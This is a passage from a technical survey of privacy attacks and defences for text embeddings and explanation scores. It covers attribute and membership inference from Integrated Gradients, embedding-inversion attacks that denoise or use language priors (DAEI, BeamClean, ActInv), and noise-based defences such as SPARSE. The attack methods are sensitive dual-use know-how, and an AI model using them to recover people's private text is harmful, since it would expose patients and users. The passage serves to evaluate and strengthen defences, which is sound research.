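Duddu and Boutet conclude that the attack works whether or not the network sees the person's sex. Their results support this for two of the four datasets when the network sees it. When it doesn't, the attack barely beats the trivial guess on the census data and doesn't beat it on the other datasets. A text embedding resembles the more dangerous setting, where the network sees the sensitive attribute, if the scored model uses dimensions that encode that attribute, as it does when the scores come from an attack model.

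Allana, Dara and colleagues repeated the attack and tried three defences in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On all four of their datasets, IG scores leaked more than scores from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at randomly shifted copies of the input. Duddu and Boutet had found no such advantage for SmoothGrad, so the ranking of methods isn't settled.

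Adding noise to the scores was the only defence that worked consistently. On census data, it cut the success of the attack on IG by up to 49%, bringing it close to random guessing. Training the network with differential privacy reduced the attack's success in only 44% of cases and increased it in the rest. Allana and colleagues explain that such training hides whether one person's record was in the training data, but not the record that the scores explain.

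IG scores can also reveal which examples a model was trained on. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju's *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) used the variance of an image's IG scores to identify 5.7% of the images used to fine-tune a classifier, while wrongly flagging 1% of other images.

### Adding noise to the scores

One remedy is to treat the scores as a private release of their own. Phan and colleagues did this in the Adaptive Laplace Mechanism. For $d$ pixels and $|D|$ pictures, they add Laplace noise to each pixel's average relevance, with scale

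$$\frac{2d}{|D|\,\varepsilon_1}.$$

This step has a privacy budget of $\varepsilon_1$. Two later steps that also use the private pictures have budgets of $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$, so the overall privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$.

Averaging the scores over many records keeps the noise small. With 768 dimensions, 60,000 records and $\varepsilon_1=1$, the noise has a scale of 0.026, which is tolerable for scores between 0 and 1. For a single text, the same formula gives a scale of 1,536. A tighter calculation for scores between 0 and 1 would halve that, but the scores would still be useless. The method suits a defender who wants to learn one set of scores from a private collection, but not one who computes scores separately for each text. Neither SPARSE nor SPARSE-WB adds noise to its scores.

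### Using only public data

Ha and colleagues avoid the extra privacy loss by keeping private data out of the scores. Their theorem for Jacobian-guided reshaping requires the defender to choose the directions, the noise sizes and the length limit from public information, and to fix them before processing any private input. This also rules out trying several settings on private texts and keeping the best.

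Their guarantee is also stronger than metric privacy. They limit the length of the stretched embedding to ρ, so any two inputs are at most 2ρ apart. Noise calibrated to that distance satisfies ordinary ε-local differential privacy for every pair of inputs and every fixed choice of directions. Random directions reduced their accuracy to chance but left the privacy guarantee unchanged. A poor choice of matrix makes their method less useful, whereas in SPARSE it weakens privacy.

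The same length limit would give SPARSE an ordinary guarantee, but it would remove most of the benefit. Suppose an embedding's squared length is spread evenly over 768 dimensions and the mask protects 77 of them. Dividing by the square roots of the mask entries stretches the other 691 dimensions a thousandfold, so the limit shrinks the embedding by almost as much. The signal in those 691 dimensions is then only about 5% stronger relative to the noise than it would be with uniform noise and the same guarantee, because giving up a tenth of the dimensions frees very little privacy budget for the rest. The protected dimensions lose nearly all their signal relative to the noise. Ha and colleagues gain more because their tasks need only a few directions and they can sacrifice the others.

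SPARSE can meet the condition by training its mask on public data, but Tsai and colleagues don't require this, and they don't count any privacy loss for the sentences used in training. A mask trained on a hospital's own notes could reveal something about the patients in them. Training on public medical text would avoid this.

### One matrix per concept

A defender can also compute one matrix for a whole concept, such as diseases, and use it for every text. The standard version of SPARSE does this, learning the mask once, offline. The proof covers any two texts that share the mask.

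The choice of which concept to protect must not depend on the text either. SPARSE lets the data owner make this choice. If a patient protects diseases only in notes that mention one, the noise pattern reveals which notes mention a disease. A separate mask for each word is even riskier, because using a "Monday" mask only on texts that mention Monday would reveal the weekday.

Xu and colleagues suggest a similar refinement for future work, using a separate matrix for each word or cluster of words. Their proof assumes a single matrix. If each cluster had its own matrix, the proof would still cover two words from the same cluster, but the noise could reveal which cluster a word came from.

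It isn't clear that SPARSE-WB meets any of these conditions, because Tsai and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the IG scores over texts or where those texts came from. If they scored each text separately, their theorem doesn't apply to SPARSE-WB at any ε, and the ε in its results only indicates how much noise they added. The theorem would apply if a defender averaged absolute IG scores over public texts for a whole concept and used the resulting matrix on every text. Nobody has reported how much of SPARSE-WB's advantage over the mask would remain after that change.

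## Attackers who adapt to the noise

An attack model trained on clean embeddings can fail on noisy ones because the noise destroyed the information, or merely because the model never met such inputs in training. Only lost information protects the text, and a test on that one model can't tell the two explanations apart. Three attackers need separate tests:

- An unchanged attacker trains on clean embeddings and applies the same model to protected ones.
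- A retrained attacker trains on protected embeddings paired with their texts.
- A noise-aware attacker also knows or estimates how the defender draws the noise, and builds that into the attack.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random draws, because secret details of a method tend to leak. *TextCrafter* (2025), a defence that learns how to perturb embeddings, instead assumes the attacker has no access to the network that shapes the perturbation. Protection measured under that assumption may not hold if the network leaks.

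Tsai and colleagues trained the GEIA, MLC and Vec2Text attacks on embeddings protected by uniform noise and by the mask, but none of the three has a component that models the noise.

### Denoising before inverting

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack called DAEI on embeddings with isotropic Gaussian noise. The attacker can send any text to the embedding service but gets back only noisy vectors, and sees one noisy vector for each text they want to recover. They know the noise is Gaussian. If they don't know its standard deviation σ, they can estimate it to within about 1% for a 768-dimensional embedding by embedding the same text ten times and measuring the spread.

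Retraining Vec2Text on noisy vectors isn't enough, because the target embedding and the embedding of each guess now both contain noise. With σ = 0.01, the noise in one vector has a length of about 0.28. The noise in the difference between two vectors has a length of about 0.39, which can hide the small differences that the corrector needs. An attacker who can query the embedding model freely could reduce the 0.39 to about 0.29 by embedding each guess ten times and averaging the results, but the noise in the target would remain.

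DAEI puts a denoiser in front of Vec2Text. Normally, one would train a denoiser $h$ by comparing its output with the clean embedding $z$, but this attacker has only the noisy version $y$. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, provides a substitute. The quantity

$$\lVert h(y)-y\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}-n\sigma^2$$

has the same average as the true squared error $\lVert h(y)-z\rVert^2$, and it doesn't contain $z$. The sum measures how closely the output follows the input, so it penalises a denoiser that lets the noise through. For a denoiser that does nothing, $h(y)=y$, the formula gives $0+2n\sigma^2-n\sigma^2=n\sigma^2$, which is exactly the expected squared length of the noise.

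The attacker trains the denoiser this way, then trains Vec2Text's inverter on denoised vectors. Next, they train the two together so that the denoiser keeps the information the inverter uses. Finally, they train the corrector on denoised versions of both the target and the guess.

Training used up to 7 million texts from web search and question-answering collections, and the tests used passages of up to 32 tokens. The table gives BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, and F1, which measures overlap in single words. Both run from 0 to 1. GTE-base is a second open embedding model.

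| Attacker | BLEU, GTR-base | F1, GTR-base | BLEU, GTE-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Vec2Text | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Retrained Vec2Text | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Denoiser, trained separately | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| DAEI | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Vec2Text without noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

On GTR-base, the noise removes 78% of the BLEU score against the unchanged attacker, 69% against the retrained attacker, and 22% against DAEI. A defender who tested only the unchanged attacker would therefore overestimate the protection. The F1 scores indicate weaker protection than BLEU does, since even the unchanged attacker recovers a substantial share of the words.

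The attack also works on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. On medical exam questions, retrained Vec2Text scores 0.17, DAEI 0.49, and Vec2Text without noise 0.67. The attacker also doesn't need to know σ exactly. A DAEI model trained for σ = 0.01 still scores 0.40 on GTR-base when the actual σ is 0.02. These noise levels are light, as a defender would choose to keep search working. The results don't show what DAEI would recover under noise as damaging as SPARSE's strongest settings.

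### Adding knowledge of language

*BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) attacks noisy token embeddings, which a user might send to a remote language model in place of the words. The attacker has the noisy vectors and the model's public table of token embeddings, but doesn't know the size of the noise.

The usual test of such a defence replaces each noisy vector with the nearest token in the table. BeamClean instead looks for the sequence of tokens $w$ that maximises

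$$p(\text{noisy vectors}\mid w)\;\times\;p(w).$$

The first factor comes from a model of the noise, and the second from a language model. Suppose the words so far are "She injects insulin for her", and the noisy vector that follows is three times as probable under "Denver" as under "diabetes". If the language model gives "diabetes" a thousand times the probability of "Denver" in that position, "diabetes" is more than 300 times as probable overall. The attack moves through the text token by token, keeps the 20 best partial sequences, and re-estimates the noise at each step.

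Kale and colleagues tested isotropic Gaussian and Laplace noise on sentences from news articles. Under Gaussian noise at ε = 15, BeamClean recovered 74% of tokens and the nearest-token attack 42%. With Gaussian noise, the nearest token is also the one most likely to have produced the vector, so BeamClean's whole gain must come from the language model. Under Laplace noise at ε = 8.5, the figures were 86% and 18%. On a set of prompts containing personal data, again at ε = 8.5, BeamClean recovered 60% of the personal details and the nearest-token attack 1.9%. A defender who relied on the nearest-token attack, which is the usual test, would have believed that nearly all of these details were safe.

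Kale and colleagues, who work at the company Protopia AI, argue that defenders need learned noise that depends on the input, but they didn't test any. Their formulas allow the size and shape of the noise to vary with the text, so a defender can't assume that such noise would stop the attack.

### Matching activations

In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers of a language model and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, consider a server that knows all the model's weights. Their attack, ActInv, starts with random token embeddings, runs them through the first five layers, and adjusts them over 2,000 steps of gradient descent to make the output match the activations the user sent. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token.

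Without noise, ActInv recovered over 98% of the tokens in users' prompts for every Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The prompts were general questions and patients' messages to doctors. Fan and Wang then added isotropic Gaussian noise to the activations without changing the attack. For the smallest Qwen3 model and the patients' messages, the attack recovered 98% of the tokens at a noise level of 0.01 and 91% at 0.1. A level of 1 cut recovery to 3% but also ruined the model's answers. At that level, the attack still recovered 68% of the tokens from a small Falcon3 model.

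Their own defence, PriPert, is closer to score-guided noise. It zeroes activations chosen with a two-point approximation to an integral of gradients along a straight path, similar to the integral IG uses. The choice of activations matters against this attack. For the smallest Qwen3 model and the general questions, zeroing the half of the activations closest to zero left recovery at 86%, while zeroing the half that PriPert selected cut it to 31%.

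The zeros a defender adds steer ActInv towards wrong prompts, because ActInv compares activations by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the true activations are (3, 4) and the defender sends (0, 4). The correct prompt has a cosine of 0.8 with what the server received, while a wrong prompt that produces (0, 4) has a cosine of 1. Fan and Wang count ActInv as an adaptive attacker because they consider cosine insensitive to zeros, but this example shows that it is sensitive to them. An adaptive attacker would compare only the nonzero entries, and the 31% may understate what that attacker would recover.

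### When concentrated noise helps the attacker

None of these three studies tested noise shaped by IG scores. Any conclusion they support about such noise is an inference, and it depends on where in the embedding the sensitive information is.

Consider an attacker who wants to tell two equally common groups of patients apart. In dimension $i$, the group averages differ by $a_i$, the embeddings vary naturally with variance $b$, and the defender adds independent noise with variance $v_i$. If the natural variation is also independent across dimensions and everything is roughly normal, the best attacker gives dimension $i$ a weight proportional to $a_i/(b+v_i)$. The groups are then $D$ standard deviations apart, where

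$$D^2=\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{b+v_i}.$$

An attacker who adapts to the noise gives a very noisy dimension almost no weight, so the noise removes that dimension's contribution but does not otherwise weaken the attack. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, derive a similar weighting for the best reconstruction of normally distributed inputs.

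Take 768 dimensions, $D=3$ without noise, and enough total noise to give every dimension a variance of $3b$. The defender can spread it equally or put all of it on 77 dimensions. These are the best attacker's accuracies:

| Where the groups differ | Equal noise | Noise on 77 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all 768 dimensions | 77% | 92% |
| Only in the 77 dimensions | 77% | 61% |

In the top row, concentrating the noise removes most of the protection. An attacker who still weights all dimensions equally would be right 77% of the time under either kind of noise, so testing only that attacker would not reveal the difference. The redundancy example, in which a second dimension held a copy of the secret, is an extreme case of the same problem.

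The bottom row supports using SPARSE. If the secret is confined to the noisy dimensions, the attacker can't recover it from the others, and adding more noise to the noisy ones pushes accuracy towards 50%. Knowing the noise distribution doesn't help the attacker much, because the added noise is independent of everything else in the embedding and so can't be predicted from the quiet dimensions.

Real embeddings probably fall between the two rows. With this much noise, concentrating it in the 77 dimensions works better than spreading it evenly only if those dimensions hold more than about 78% of the squared difference between the groups. With a sixth of the noise, 40% is enough. SPARSE-WB had its largest measured advantage over uniform noise at the strong settings, where the required share is highest.

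An attacker wouldn't need the defender's scores to find the weights, because a classifier trained on protected embeddings can learn them from examples. An attacker who can embed one text repeatedly can also measure the noise in each dimension. With ten repeats, the variance estimate for a single dimension has an error of nearly 50%, but that would still be accurate enough to reveal a mask that makes some dimensions thousands of times noisier than others.

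DAEI could probably be adapted to SPARSE's noise too. In 768 dimensions, that noise is close to Gaussian in each coordinate, and the formula for training the denoiser has a version for noise whose size varies by dimension. If dimensions are correlated before noise is added, a denoiser can partly restore a noisy dimension from correlated ones that received less noise. When two dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, one accounts for 81% of the other's variance.

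SPARSE's results on STS12 at ε = 5 fit this concern. Compared with uniform noise, the mask reduces leakage by 41% against Vec2Text but only 9% against MLC, perhaps because MLC is better at ignoring the noisy dimensions. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### Limits that hold for every attack

The accuracies in the table hold for any attacker, but only because the example fixes how the embeddings are distributed. Maeng and colleagues derived a limit of this kind for real encoders. For an input $x$ with $d$ numbers and any reconstruction $\hat x$, they proved that

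$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}(I)+\operatorname{Tr}(S)}.$$

The matrix $I$ is the average Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the input show up in the noisy release. The matrix $S$ describes how much the attacker knows about typical inputs beforehand, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Hwang and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with

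$$\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\big((I+S)^{-1}\big),$$

which is never smaller and can be much larger when the release reveals some directions and hides others. Suppose an input has two independent numbers, each with variance 1, and the release has a Fisher information of 100 about one and 0 about the other. The 2023 limit is 2/102, or about 0.02. The new one is ½(1/101 + 1), or about 0.5, and that is correct: the attacker learns one number almost exactly and nothing about the other.

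A limit of 0.5 does not protect the secret if the secret is the number that the attacker learns. For the same reason, the limit is a poor measure of how well score-guided noise protects a secret. For 768 independent normal dimensions with variance 1 and an average noise variance of 3, the limit is 0.75 with equal noise and 0.10 with all the noise on 77 dimensions. These values are the same whichever dimensions hold the secret. Hwang and colleagues also prove a version that measures error in a chosen function of the input. A defender could choose a function that returns only the sensitive part of the input, but would first have to know which part that is.

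The limits assume that the encoder is differentiable and that the inputs have a smooth probability density. Images have one only after a little noise is added, and text doesn't have one because it is made of discrete tokens. The limits also require an estimate of $S$ from data, and Maeng and colleagues warn that underestimating the attacker's prior knowledge makes the limit wrong. Hwang and colleagues estimated $S$ with image generators and tested their limits on synthetic data, handwritten digits and small photographs, but not on text. No attack beat the limits at their recommended settings, but some did under a looser rule for deciding which directions count as hidden.

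Even a correct limit covers only the average squared error, which reveals little about how many words an attacker can recover. DAEI's denoiser, trained alone, removed 29% of the squared error from GTR-base embeddings. When it was trained together with the inverter, it removed slightly less, but BLEU rose from 0.36 to 0.49. Maeng and colleagues note that preventing close reconstruction doesn't necessarily prevent attribute inference.
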